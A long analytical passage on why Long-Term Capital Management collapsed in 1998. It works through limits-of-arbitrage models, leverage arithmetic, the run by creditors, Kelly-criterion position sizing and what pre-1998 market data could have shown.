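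Their model has three periods and one unit of an asset, whose true value V everyone will recognise in the third period. Until then, some traders are too pessimistic and spend only V − S on the asset, where S measures their pessimism. Arbitrageurs spend F. Since there is one unit to buy, its price is the total that both groups spend:

p₁ = V − S₁ + F₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

This assumes that arbitrageurs invest everything they have in the first period. What they have in the second depends on how they did:

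F₂ = F₁ − a × F₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁)

Here F₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁) is their trading loss, and a is the total fall in their funds for each dollar of that loss. If a is 1, their funds fall only by the trading loss. If a is 2, investors also withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost.

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, V is 1, F₁ is 0.2, a is 1.2, and pessimism deepens from 0.3 to 0.4.

1. The price in the first period is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Arbitrageurs hold 0.222 units (0.2/0.9) and will gain 11 percent if the price returns to 1.
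2. Pessimism deepens and the price falls. Arbitrageurs lose money, investors withdraw some of the rest, and the price falls further. Solving the two equations for the second period together gives a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164.
3. The possible gain is now 31 percent, but arbitrageurs have 18 percent less money. They hold 0.214 units, so they have sold some of the asset at its cheapest.

The same equations show how much depends on the investors' reaction.

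| Fall in funds per dollar of trading loss (a) | Price in period 2 | Arbitrageurs' funds | Units held | Gain if the price returns to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (investors replace every loss) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.167 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

With patient investors, arbitrageurs buy more as the price falls. If a, which measures how strongly investors withdraw money after losses, is 3, arbitrageurs have no money left to invest, and the price drops to what it would be without them.

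Arbitrageurs can protect themselves by holding back some cash. In the example with a at 1.2, they do better to hold some back if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 percent. Rosenfeld told Reeder that LTCM's partners considered doing this when opportunities were poor, but thought that investors should decide how much to commit to such trades. The fund therefore always took its full planned risk, and at the end of 1997 it returned spare capital instead of saving it for a crisis.

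The model fits other hedge funds more closely than it fits LTCM, whose investors could not withdraw their money. Kaplanis described managers of those other funds selling in August because they feared withdrawals. But F also includes what arbitrageurs can borrow, and Shleifer and Vishny warned that creditors may matter at least as much as investors. Creditors usually want repayment as soon as the collateral is worth little more than the debt, and they may get their money out before investors do. LTCM was therefore vulnerable mainly to its creditors.

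### Losing money on a sure thing

Liu and Longstaff (2000), in *Losing Money on Arbitrages*, studied a trader whose investors cannot withdraw and who knows that a price gap will close on a fixed date. The gap A still moves at random until then:

change in A = −[αA / (T − t)] × dt + σ × (random shock)

T is the closing date, t is today and dt is a short time interval. The first term pulls the gap towards zero, more strongly as T approaches, and α sets the strength of the pull. σ is the volatility of the gap. Lenders require the trader to hold capital of λ for each unit of the trade, so capital of W supports at most W/λ units.

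For a trader who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, a common way to represent a dislike of large losses, the best position is

N = [r + α / (T − t)] × |A| × W / σ², up to the limit of W/λ

where r is the interest rate. Suppose that α is 1, λ is $1, the gap has a volatility of $1 a year and interest is negligible. If the gap is 25 cents and has a year to run, the trader should hold only a quarter of the maximum. A trader at the maximum who sees the gap widen has to sell at a loss, because less capital supports fewer units, and then has less money to invest when the gap is wide. With three months to run, the pull is four times as strong, and the same gap justifies the maximum position.

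Even a trader who follows the best strategy will probably be losing money at some point. In Liu and Longstaff's simulations, the portfolio typically fell below its starting value at some stage on more than 96 percent of paths, even with settings that guaranteed a better final result than a riskless investment. For a portfolio that began at 100, the average low point ranged from about 98 to 60, depending on the settings. On some paths, the portfolio lost more than three-quarters of its value in the first quarter of the period. LTCM's loss of 52 percent by the end of August therefore does not by itself show that its trades were bad.

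Liu and Longstaff suggest that LTCM's best level of leverage may have been much higher than other firms', because its spreads had usually converged fast and it had negotiated low margins. But the trader in their model knows how volatile the spread is and when it will close, and can always sell a little without moving the price. LTCM had to estimate how fast its spreads would converge from the same past data that Jorion thought misleading, and in August it often could not sell at all.

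### The arithmetic of leverage

LTCM began 1998 with about $125 billion of assets and $4.7 billion of capital, a ratio of 27:1. According to Richmond Fed figures, it lost $553 million on 21 August, which left it with $2.9 billion of capital. With assets unchanged, the loss raised the ratio from 36:1 to 43:1. By the end of August, capital was down to $2.3 billion and the ratio was over 50:1.

At 27:1, capital of $2.3 billion supports only about $61 billion of assets, so the fund would have had to sell about half of what it owned. Selling also costs money when buyers are scarce. If assets are A, capital is E, the target ratio is L and each dollar of sales loses c dollars, the fund must sell

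X = (A − L × E) / (1 − c × L)

After August's loss, the fund's assets, A, were about $123 billion. If selling cost nothing, the required sales, X, would be $61 billion. At a cost of one cent per dollar sold, X rises to $84 billion, because every sale uses up capital and so requires more sales. At about 1.9 cents per dollar, selling everything would leave no capital. The fund would get into trouble even sooner if its sales also lowered the price of the assets it kept.

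The other way to restore the ratio was to raise capital. Kolman puts the fund's debt by then at $100 billion and calculates that another $1.5 billion would have brought the ratio back to 26:1. J.P. Morgan and then Goldman Sachs tried to find the money. Rosenfeld told Reeder that on a typical day they would line up $200–300 million, while the fund lost as much in the markets. The partners would not accept small sums, because they wanted new investors to bet only on the trades, not on whether LTCM would survive.

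MacKenzie plays down leverage as an explanation. He likens citing it to blaming a plane crash on the aircraft having left the ground, and notes that the five biggest investment banks also had average leverage of 27:1 at the end of 1998. That helps explain why few people worried about LTCM's borrowing beforehand. But an investment bank can use its other income to carry a trading desk through a bad year, as Salomon did in 1987, while LTCM had no parent to do this.

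### The run in September

Meriwether faxed his letter on 2 September, and Merton recalled that it was on the internet five minutes later. Meriwether told MacKenzie that he would have understood the following weeks better if he had lived through the Depression, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks.

LTCM owned a few hurricane bonds, which pay extra interest but lose value if a storm causes heavy insurance claims. Their price fell 20 percent on the day of the letter, though the chance of a hurricane had not changed. Rosenfeld gave Reeder an example of how such a fall hurt a borrower. LTCM might have borrowed $1.05 million against a bond with a face value of $1 million. If the lender then decided, without any trade taking place, that the bond was worth only 70 percent of face value, LTCM would have had to record a loss of $350,000 and find that much cash to replace part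 of the loan.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale with the options that LTCM had sold on stock indices. If the fund failed, a bank that had bought these options would lose the contract but keep the collateral, so it wanted as much collateral as possible beforehand. It could get more by assuming a higher implied volatility. Ignoring interest and dividends, raising the assumed volatility from 30 to 40 percent adds about $80 million to the value of five-year options on $1 billion of shares. LTCM had the right to dispute a valuation by asking three other dealers for prices, but those dealers also expected it to fail.

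Rosenfeld told MacKenzie that unfavourable pricing of the options cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its losses in September. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a banker whose firm had bought options from LTCM admitted the practice. The banker said that if the fund was going to default, his bank would "rather be short at 40 than 30", and that everybody pushed volatility up. MacKenzie also cites Cai, who studied futures trading and found that market makers often bought a minute or two before LTCM's broker did, apparently because they had guessed that the broker was about to buy.

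The size of the effect is less certain. Rosenfeld told Reeder that option prices came to imply stock-market moves of 3–4 percent a day for five years, or roughly 50–65 percent a year. JWM Partners supplied averages for September of only 30–36 percent. Quotations may have reached Rosenfeld's figures for a few days, or he may have remembered the worst of them. Some of the rise in implied volatility would have happened without a run, because stock markets had become more volatile.

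Hostile pricing of the options was probably not decisive on its own. Even if it cost LTCM the full $1 billion, without that loss the fund would still have had only about $1.4 billion when the banks stepped in. With assets still above $100 billion, its leverage ratio would have been more than 70:1. The run also cannot explain the $1.8 billion the fund lost in August, before its troubles were public. LTCM's own broker, Bear Stearns, set the final deadline when it told the partners that they would have no access to their cash or positions after Wednesday 23 September. Without that access, they could not have met any further demand for collateral.

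### Royal Dutch and Shell

The fund's trade in Royal Dutch and Shell shares is a good test of the partners' argument because the price gap was obvious and eventually closed. In 1997 Royal Dutch cost about 8 percent more than Shell for an equal claim on their shared income, and LTCM expected a change in British tax law to make Shell more attractive. The premium began to rise in early 1998 for reasons that are still unclear. It at times exceeded 17 percent during the crisis, but had disappeared by spring 2001.

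Suppose a fund had put $100 on each side in 1997 and only the price of Royal Dutch moved. When the premium reached 17 percent, the fund would have been down about $8.30. A fund that began the trade then could expect to make $14.50 if the premium vanished, almost twice the $7.40 available in 1997. As the partners claimed, the loss and the better opportunity came from the same price movement. A fund with only $8 of capital behind the trade would have had to close it just as it became most attractive.

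The example also shows that the strategy needed patience. The original trade would have made its $7.40 over nearly four years, or about $2 a year. *Arbitrage* notes that the extra dividends from holding Shell did not cover the cost of financing the position. A shortfall of $2 a year would have wiped out the profit, even though the bet on the premium was right. A fund that began at 17 percent would have had a much better margin, about $5.80 a year, but it would still have had to wait two and a half years, longer than the typical range in Meriwether's letter. Unlike bonds, the shares also had no maturity date on which the gap had to close.

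### What the portfolio earned after the rescue

If the trades were as good as Meriwether claimed in September, whoever took them over should have done well. Reeder puts the fourteen banks' profit at about 10 percent of the money they put in. Over the fifteen months until the consortium finished selling, that comes to roughly 8 percent a year, and more if the banks got some of their capital back early. The Fed's main interest rate was about 5 percent, so the banks earned a modest reward for the risk they took.

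This is weak support for the partners, but it is hardly a fair test, because the banks wanted to close the positions rather than wait for the best price. Rosenfeld told Reeder that Warren Buffett would have doubled his money in a year if his bid had succeeded and he had left the portfolio alone as planned. Rosenfeld was a partner himself, made this calculation afterwards, and gave no figures to support it. The banks' profit shows that the portfolio still had some value to owners who could not be forced to sell, but not that most of the trades would have recovered their losses, since the banks bought in after prices had fallen.

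### Patience as an assumption

The main objection to the partners' case is that they had to predict how lenders would behave and based the prediction largely on good years. Meriwether's assurance that "our financing is in place" was true in the sense that many loans could not be called in early. But the loan agreements did not fix how lenders would value the collateral or the options along the way. The money LTCM had set aside for higher haircuts did not protect it from banks that gained by assuming it would fail.

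The group's experience at Salomon may have misled it. In 1987 it learned that a trader who holds on through a crisis can make a lot of money afterwards. But Salomon had made it possible to hold on, and the partners took the strategy to a fund whose survival depended on outside lenders. Their record from 1994 to 1997 showed how quickly gaps closed while lenders trusted LTCM, but not how the same lenders would treat a fund that had just lost half its capital.

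Some partners saw the danger. Siconolfi et al. report that Scholes pressed his colleagues at risk meetings by asking, "What if you had to get out?" He, Merton and Mullins also doubted that the fund was setting aside enough collateral for trades in exotic securities such as Danish mortgage bonds. Kolman points out that many firms limit such risks by forcing traders to sell once losses reach a set level. Relative-value traders usually avoid these limits because they assume prices will return to normal.

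Others inside LTCM put less blame on the lenders. In an interview published by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, the fund's former general counsel blamed "fatally flawed" VaR models and too much leverage. Meriwether conceded to MacKenzie that the "nature of the world had changed" and that LTCM had not recognised it.

Rosenfeld still thought the trades offered a small advantage, but he came to believe that neither a hedge fund nor an investment bank should hold them. He told Reeder that they belonged in bond portfolios with very little borrowing, because a firm that makes good money for six years and loses it all in the seventh is not a business. Borrowing so little would have removed most of the danger that lenders posed, but it would also have removed most of the profit.

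## The view that the positions were too large

Rosenfeld came to believe that LTCM's trades belonged in portfolios with very little borrowing. If he was right, the fund's main error was taking positions that were too large. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets took a similar view in 1999, when it told Congress that the principal issue was how to restrain excessive leverage. Lleo and Ziemba (2014) say in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives* that LTCM overbet. They think most trading disasters happen when traders take positions that are too large and less diversified than they look, and a bad scenario then occurs.

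### How large the fund was

In August 1998 LTCM held nearly four times the assets of the next largest hedge fund. Most hedge funds that reported to the futures regulator had less than $2 of assets for each dollar of capital, while LTCM had $28 at the end of 1997. The fund was also large within particular markets. Several of its futures positions exceeded 5 percent of open interest (all the contracts outstanding), and a few were well above 10 percent. The Working Group thought the fund's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

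An investor who holds a tenth of a market cannot sell quickly without moving the price, even if they have borrowed little. Lleo and Ziemba add that in 1998 LTCM sold its most easily traded positions first, although Merton and Scholes had recommended selling some of everything. The remaining portfolio was therefore even harder to sell.

Those who think the positions were too large argue that with smaller ones, the fund could have waited for prices to recover. They cite the stock-index options, which LTCM sold at an implied volatility of about 22 percent. Implied volatility reached 30 and then 40 percent in the crisis, and in Japan it had passed 70 percent in 1990–91 and stayed high for months. Ignoring interest and dividends, five-year options on $1 billion of shares are worth about $190 million at 22 percent, $345 million at 40 percent and $570 million at 70 percent. To survive a rise like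 Japan's, a seller would have needed about $370 million in reserve for every $1 billion of shares.

Their counterexample is George Soros, who said his funds had risked 10 percent of their money in Russia and lost it all, about $2 billion, but were still up 21 percent in 1998.

### Why lenders allowed it

Lenders can limit a fund by demanding more collateral as its positions grow, or by refusing further business. LTCM's lenders did little of either. When a bank entered a swap with the fund, collateral normally covered only the contract's current value, which is about zero at the start. A cautious bank also asks for initial margin, which is extra collateral to cover price moves between a default and the day the bank replaces the contract. The Working Group found that LTCM's trading partners generally did not ask for it.

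Suppose a swap gains or loses $3.5 million per basis point, as in the $5 billion trade described earlier. If LTCM defaulted and rates moved ten basis points against the bank before it could replace the swap, the bank would lose $35 million that no collateral covered. Because the swaps required no initial margin, LTCM could also enter more of them without putting up any capital, so the contract terms did not slow its growth.

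No lender saw the whole portfolio. About 75 firms traded with the fund through repo and about 50 through derivatives. At the end of 1997, its privately negotiated derivatives had a face value of $1.3 trillion, an average of $26 billion for each of those 50 firms. A bank could stay within its own limit for LTCM without knowing that dozens of others were dealing on a similar scale. The fund's accounts gave totals but little information about which risks it had concentrated on.

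The GAO blamed lenders for relaxing their own rules. The Working Group explains that by doing so they gained steady income from hedge funds' trades and, in LTCM, a client that would take on risks they wanted to shed. Competition for such clients had gradually weakened the terms lenders set, and eventually the only effective limit on LTCM's size was the one its partners chose.

LTCM's partners probably chose the size of their positions because they thought it was safe. The Working Group notes that they had an incentive to choose a high limit, since leverage raised both returns and fees on each dollar of capital. But LTCM is a poor example of managers gambling with other people's money. Lleo and Ziemba cite a model in which performance fees encourage excessive risk, though much less when managers own at least 30 percent of the fund. LTCM's partners owned about a third of theirs in early 1998.

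### The return of capital in 1997

At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to investors, which cut its capital by 36 percent, from roughly $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The fund apparently did not reduce its positions, so with $129 billion of assets, its leverage ratio rose from about 17:1 to 27:1.

The decision to reduce capital looked reasonable on LTCM's own figures. Its risk model put the standard deviation of profits at $206 million a month, equivalent to less than 10 percent of capital a year before the reduction and about 15 percent after it. Investors had agreed to 20 percent. Good trades were also becoming scarce. In 1997 the fund returned less than 20 percent after fees, while American shares gained 31 percent. Spreading the same profits over less capital would raise the return. Lleo and Ziemba call the decision a "huge mistake" and blame greed.

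If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion in safe assets, the same losses in 1998 would have taken about 60 percent of its capital instead of more than 90 percent. At the end of August it would have had $5 billion in capital and a leverage ratio of about 25:1 on its trading positions, instead of more than 50:1. Other firms would have had less reason to expect a default, so the run in September might never have started.

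This assumes that the partners would not have used the money to take even more risk, which Lleo and Ziemba concede they might have done. Victor Haghani, a founding partner who helped run the London office, said in *What LTCM co-founder Victor Haghani learned from its collapse* (Powell, 2023) that with hindsight the partners wished they had kept the capital. The investors who received it had complained at the time.

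### How much to bet

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a standard in 1956 for judging whether a position is too large. He argued that a gambler should bet the amount that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds. *The Missing Billionaires* (Haghani and White, 2023) illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A gambler starts with $1 million and bets a fixed fraction of current wealth on heads, at even odds, 25 times.

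| Fraction bet each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of losing half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 million | $1.46 million | 3% |
| 20% | $2.67 million | $1.65 million | 15% |
| 40% | $6.85 million | $0.94 million | 41% |

The average rises with the size of the bet because a few enormous wins dominate it. A gambler who bets everything each time has the highest average, $95 million, but will almost certainly lose everything. The median, or typical result, is highest when the gambler bets 20 percent. At 40 percent the typical gambler loses money, even though the odds on every bet are favourable.

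A fund that trades continuously faces the same problem. Let f be its position size as a multiple of its actual size. At the actual size, let m be the expected yearly return on capital above the interest rate, and s the yearly volatility.

1. Over a short time Δt, the fund's return x averages f × m × Δt, and x² averages about f² × s² × Δt.
2. Wealth is multiplied by 1 + x each time, so long-run growth depends on the average of log(1 + x). For small x, this is close to x − x²/2.
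3. Substituting the averages and dividing by Δt gives the yearly growth rate above interest:

growth = fm − f²s²/2

The second term is the amount by which volatility reduces compound growth. A fund that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent has 75 cents left of each dollar, although its average return was zero. Doubling the position doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

The slope of the growth rate is m − fs², so growth is greatest where the slope is zero:

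best f = m / s²

Lleo and Ziemba define overbetting as taking a position above the best f, the fraction of capital that gives the fastest long-run growth, because a larger position brings both more risk and slower growth. Growth falls to zero at twice the best f, and beyond that the fund shrinks.

### The rule applied to LTCM

Investors earned an excess return of roughly 25 percent each year from 1994 to 1997, after fees. With the modelled volatility of 14.5 percent, the best f is 0.25/0.145², or about 12. Under the rule, LTCM should therefore have held about twelve times its actual position, with a leverage ratio of more than 300:1. At that ratio, a fall of a third of one percent in asset value would have wiped out the fund.

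Rahl's alternative samples implied a volatility of about 60 percent. If the excess return was 10 percent, the best f is 0.10/0.60², or 0.28, so LTCM's positions should have been about a quarter of their actual size.

| Expected excess return (m) | Volatility (s) | Best size, as a multiple of actual | Yearly growth at the actual size, above interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.5% | 11.9 | 24% |
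| 10% | 14.5% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 25% | 60% | 0.7 | 7% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.3 | −8% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of more than forty. Volatility accounts for most of the difference because the formula squares it, so a fourfold error in s changes the answer about seventeenfold.

Whether LTCM's positions were too large depends on the estimates of excess return and volatility. If the excess return was 10 percent, the position was too large only if volatility exceeded 32 percent, and it would have shrunk the fund only if volatility exceeded 45 percent. For a return of 25 percent, the thresholds are 50 and 71 percent. LTCM's measured volatility up to July 1998 was 11 percent. Including August's loss raises the figure for the whole record to about 24 percent, and adding September's raises it to about 45 percent. But nobody could have known about those losses when LTCM chose its positions,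 and the run on the fund caused part of September's loss. In their account of LTCM, Lleo and Ziemba estimate neither the excess return nor the volatility, so their claim that it overbet relies on the same judgement as Jorion's, that the fund was much riskier than its model implied.

### What uncertainty does to the right size

A fund that cannot tell which estimates are right should not average the recommended sizes. The growth formula is linear in m and in s², so the fund should average those instead:

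best f = average of m / average of s²

If LTCM had been 90 percent sure of its own figures (m of 25 percent and s of 14.5 percent) and had given a 10 percent chance to the pessimistic ones (10 and 60 percent), the average of m would have been 23.5 percent and the average of s² 0.055. The best size would then have dropped from 12 times the actual position to 4.3 times. At even odds it would have dropped to 0.9 times, slightly less than LTCM held, whereas averaging the two recommended sizes would have given about six times.

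Uncertainty about the return matters for another reason. A fund that overestimates m will bet too much, and the resulting loss of growth increases with the square of the error. With n years of data, the estimate of m has a typical error of about u = s/√n. If the fund multiplies its calculated size by a safety factor c, its growth averages

[cm² − c²(m² + u²)/2] / s²

which is greatest when

c = m² / (m² + u²)

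With four years of data, a true excess return of 25 percent and volatility of 14.5 percent, the correction factor c is 0.92, so the correction hardly matters. If the true excess return is 10 percent and volatility is 60 percent, the uncertainty in the estimated return, u, is 30 percentage points and c is only 0.1. That would cut the right position size from 28 percent of LTCM's actual position to about 3 percent. Four good years therefore justify a large bet only if the fund already knows that its volatility is low.

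Practitioners often allow for such errors by betting half the Kelly amount, which gives up only a quarter of the growth and halves the volatility. Bernstein (2023), in *Sex Lies Optimizing Utility*, a review of Haghani and White's book, points out that half Kelly is a special case of a rule that Robert Merton derived in 1969, long before he became a partner in LTCM:

best f = m / (γs²)

Here γ measures how much an investor dislikes risk. A γ of 1 gives the Kelly position, and a γ of 2 gives half the Kelly position. On LTCM's own estimates, even half Kelly would have allowed a position six times as large as the one it held. A stronger dislike of risk would not have made the partners shrink the fund unless they had also doubted their estimates.

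All these formulas assume that a fund can adjust its position continuously at no cost. In August 1998 LTCM's leverage rose as its capital fell, and the fund could not sell enough to bring leverage back down. A fund that may be unable to sell should start with a smaller position than the formulas give.

### Victor Haghani's own stake

Haghani later made bet size his main subject. He had put 80 percent of his family's wealth into the fund, and he took what he calls "a nine-figure hit", according to a review of his book republished by Elm Wealth, the investment firm he founded in 2011. He told Powell that he would still have invested a lot, "just not as much".

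He also tested how other people size their bets. He and a colleague gave finance students and professionals $25 and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60 percent of the time, with winnings capped at $250. In Rational Reminder's *What Happened to All the Billionaires?*, a podcast interview, he recalls that about a quarter of the players went bust and only about a quarter came close to the cap. Betting a steady 10 or 20 percent of their money on each flip would have given them a 94 percent chance of reaching it. Financial training evidently does not prevent people from betting too much, even when they know the odds. LTCM's partners had a harder task because they did not know the odds.

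To calculate Haghani's ideal stake in the fund, he and White assume an expected return of 20 percent, an interest rate of 5 percent, volatility of 15 percent in normal times and a risk aversion (γ) of 2. With these numbers, Merton's formula gives a stake of 3.3 times his wealth, so he would have had to borrow. But they also assume a 0.5 percent chance each year that the fund loses 90 percent of its value, which lowers the best stake to about 90 percent of his wealth. If that chance were 5 percent a year, the best stake would be about half his wealth.

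On the first of these assumptions, an 80 percent stake looks acceptable. However, Haghani and White also assume that half his net worth was in LTCM's management company, which would become worthless in the same disaster. He therefore stood to lose much more than his investment in the fund, so his stake should have been smaller.

His argument is about how much one person should have invested in LTCM. An investor with only 5 percent of their wealth in the fund could have borne its collapse easily. Bernstein complains that the book offers little on whether the fund's own bets were too large. He thinks some of them obviously were, because a shock like Russia's default comes along every five years or so. That is reasonable for the default, but the swap spread movements that followed were much rarer. Haghani still defends the fund's appetite for leverage and risk, according to the notes to *Risk,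 Ruin, Reinvention & Resilience* (2026), a Richer, Wiser, Happier podcast interview.

### Whether size explains the collapse

MacKenzie accepts that excessive leverage is an "almost tautologically correct" explanation, and objects to it for that reason. A fund with little debt would have survived whatever moved prices in 1998. Leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable, but not why swap spreads widened or correlations jumped.

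His comparison with the big investment banks, whose leverage also averaged 27:1, is less persuasive. The Working Group, which supplied that average, considers the ratio of assets to capital an inadequate measure of risk. That weakens both his comparison and the Working Group's own emphasis on 28:1. Investment banks were not a reliable benchmark for safety either, as the failure of Lehman Brothers showed ten years later.

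MacKenzie is right that LTCM's size does not explain the first price moves, but it probably made the later ones worse, since sales by such a large holder push prices down further. He reports that JWM Partners, Meriwether's next firm, held similar trades with less capital and lower leverage, and roughly broke even in September 2001, the month of the terrorist attacks on America. This fits the view that smaller positions would have saved LTCM, but it fits the imitation view equally well, because other firms had also cut back by then, perhaps to a tenth of the capital they had once committed to such trades.

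The best reply to MacKenzie is that position size is the one thing a fund can control without forecasting. LTCM knew its share of each futures market and could have decided how large a loss it wanted to survive, even though it could not control Russia, its imitators or its lenders and did not know its true volatility. If its positions had been a quarter as large, the price moves of 1998 would have cost it about 23 percent of its capital, and it could probably have held its trades until they recovered.

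Such a limit would have reduced returns sharply in the good years. With a quarter of the positions and the rest of the capital earning 5 percent interest, the fund's gross return in 1995 would have been about 18 percent instead of 59 percent, leaving investors about 12 percent after fees. In 1997 they would have received around 6 percent. Few investors would have paid LTCM's fees for such returns, and the partners would have had to accept them for four years to guard against a loss they had little reason to expect from their own record.

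## What the data before 1998 could have shown

LTCM's own record gave its partners little reason to expect a disaster, but it covered only four years, and markets had been through several crises before the fund opened. The four explanations for the collapse imply different lessons from those crises. If LTCM fitted its estimates to a calm period, data from more volatile years should show much larger moves in the same spreads. If imitators caused the losses, older data might show single trades going wrong, but not all of them together. If the funding failed, as the partners believed, older data should show price gaps that widened and then closed. If the positions were too large, a single earlier crisis would be enough to show that a fund had to be able to survive another.

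### Three earlier crises

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 23 percent. Hu, Pan and Wang, in *Noise as Information for Illiquidity*, measure what such crises did to the prices of US government bonds. For every trading day from 1987 to 2011 they fit a smooth curve to the yields of Treasury securities, then calculate how far individual bonds stray from it:

noise = √[ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n ]

Here yᵢ is the actual yield of bond i, ŷᵢ is the yield the curve implies, and n is the number of bonds, usually about 100. Arbitrageurs normally buy the bonds that look cheap and sell the ones that look expensive, so noise rises when they run short of money or stop trading. The noise averaged 3.6 basis points.

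Noise in Treasury prices rose above 13 basis points in the 1987 crash, compared with a peak of 5.9 after LTCM's collapse. The record before 1998 therefore included a day when Treasury prices were much further out of line than they were in 1998. Part of the difference may come from worse data in 1987, because the price database switched to a better source of quotations in 1996.

The crash had much less effect on the trade in new and old Treasury bonds. On 19 October noise was 4.5 standard deviations above its average, but the premium on the newest five-year bond was only half a standard deviation above normal, and the premium on the newest ten-year bond was slightly below normal. A trader who had studied only these premiums would have found no warning in the crash.

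Hu and colleagues also note that the disturbance of 1987 was brief, unlike the savings-and-loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, when many American mortgage lenders failed. Meriwether's group had profited from the recovery at Salomon, so more data on 1987 would have strengthened the case for patience.

The European currency crisis of September 1992 was a different kind of shock. Heavy selling forced Britain and Italy out of the system that tied their currencies to the German mark, and investors demanded much higher yields on Italian bonds than on German ones. The crisis showed how badly a bet on European convergence could go. But LTCM had tested for a failure of monetary union and limited its exposure to one, and in 1998 monetary union went ahead. Hu and colleagues do not include the 1992 crisis among the episodes in which they found large jumps in the noise in US Treasury prices.

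In 1994 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 3 to 5.5 percent and bond prices fell heavily. The whole yield curve moved, but the gaps between the yields of neighbouring bonds apparently changed little. Hu and colleagues use three randomly chosen days in 1994 to illustrate a normal market. Three days are weak evidence, but LTCM's 28 percent return that year also suggests that its spreads did not move far against it. Adding 1994 to a sample would probably have made the fund look safer.

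### Would eleven years have been enough?

The historian Niall Ferguson made the best-known case for a longer sample in *Wall Street Lays Another Egg* (Vanity Fair, 2008). He wrote that LTCM's partners "knew plenty of mathematics but not enough history". Their models, he said, used five years of data. Eleven years would have captured the 1987 crash, and eighty would have captured Russia's default after the 1917 revolution.

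They certainly knew about the 1987 crash. According to *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a 2009 Bank of England speech, the crash in many respects gave rise to value at risk as a standard tool. Ferguson's claim is more interesting as a point about samples, because it raises the question of whether six more years of data would have given the model a very different result.

Little earlier data existed for swap spreads. Banks invented swaps in the early 1980s, and Bloomberg's series for the ten-year spread begins in 1988, according to Treasury & Risk's *U.S. 10-Year Swap Spreads Reach Record Lows* (2015). The partners may have had older quotes from Salomon, but those came from a young market with few traders.

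A better warning about swaps came from 1974, before anyone traded them. Duarte, Longstaff and Yu, in *Risk and Return in Fixed-Income Arbitrage*, point out that the gap between the rates on bank deposits and Treasury bills reached nearly 500 basis points around the time of the oil embargo. In 1998 LTCM mostly received the swap spread and paid the difference between Libor and the repo rate, which averaged 27 basis points from 1988 to 2004. At a swap spread of 50, the trade would earn 23 basis points a year, or 230 over ten years. If the difference rose to 500 for six months, the extra cost would be about 237 basis points, more than ten years' income. Bank deposits and Treasury bills are only rough substitutes for Libor and repo, but the example shows that the trade was exposed to the risk of a banking crisis. Eleven years of data would have begun more than a decade after the 1974 episode.

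The 1987 crash bears most directly on the index options. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) describes the whole trade as a bet that an implied volatility of 20 percent was too high compared with a historical 13. Suppose that volatility was 13 percent a year throughout the eleven years, apart from one day on which the index fell 23 percent:

1. Eleven ordinary years contribute a total variance of 11 × 0.13² = 0.186.
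2. The crash adds 0.23² = 0.053, for a total of 0.239.
3. Dividing by eleven and taking the square root gives 14.7 percent a year.

The turbulent days around the crash would raise the figure a little, but it would still be well below 20 percent. On this evidence, LTCM would have kept selling options. The average also doesn't show that much of the variance came on one day, when a seller could hardly have adjusted a hedge. The stress test in which stock exchanges fell by a third in a day tested for that danger better than a longer sample would have.

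Share prices had also fallen further before 1998. The S&P 500 dropped 30 percent from peak to trough in 1987 and 19 percent in 1998, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. But LTCM lost money on the price of five-year options, which had hardly any market in 1987. Japan in 1990–91 was a closer precedent than the 1987 crash.

### Averaging away a crisis

Even if every one of LTCM's thirteen trades had existed in 1987, a longer sample would have changed its estimates surprisingly little. Suppose that it covers 132 months, of which 131 are normal. In the other month, every trade is five times as volatile as usual and the correlation between trades rises from 0.1 to 0.7. If each trade's normal variance is 1, then over the whole sample

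variance = (131 × 1 + 25) / 132 = 1.18

correlation = (131 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.7) / (131 + 25) = 0.20

Volatility therefore rises by only 9 percent, less than the 25 percent that LTCM had already added to its volatility estimate for the dollar swap spread. The correlation doubles but stays below the 0.3 that the partners used in some of their analyses. Together the two changes raise the portfolio's estimated volatility by about a third, so August's loss equals about eight standard deviations instead of about ten.

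If the fund had estimated its risk from the crisis month alone, the estimate would have been ten times as high, and the August loss would have been about one standard deviation. The longer sample contains this information, but an ordinary average almost erases it, which is the problem Chow and colleagues set out to solve. A fund that took the crisis month seriously would have had to cut its positions by about nine-tenths to keep the same estimated risk, and few partners or investors would have accepted such a cut because of one month a decade earlier.

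The crash gave some evidence that different trades could fail together. Treasury mispricing and stock-market volatility jumped on the same day, so bond arbitrage and option selling were less independent than they looked in calm years. Over their full sample, Hu and colleagues find that changes in the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of American shares, explain 12 percent of the monthly variation in noise, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Even though the sample includes the crises of 1998 and 2008, this correlation is only slightly higher than the figure in the partners' cautious analyses and half the 0.7 that Leahy reported for the crisis.

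Price data from before 1998 could not show who would hold the trades that year. If overlapping positions caused much of the rise in correlation, data from 1987 could not have shown that effect, because far fewer firms held those trades then.

Eighty years of data would have helped even less. LTCM needed no historical database to know that Russia might default, and little of its loss came from Russia anyway. It needed to know how a Russian default would affect British swap spreads and American index options, and the events of 1918 could not have shown that. An article in The New York Times (2008) took nearly the opposite view to Ferguson's, calling history "at best an imprecise guide" to financial risk.

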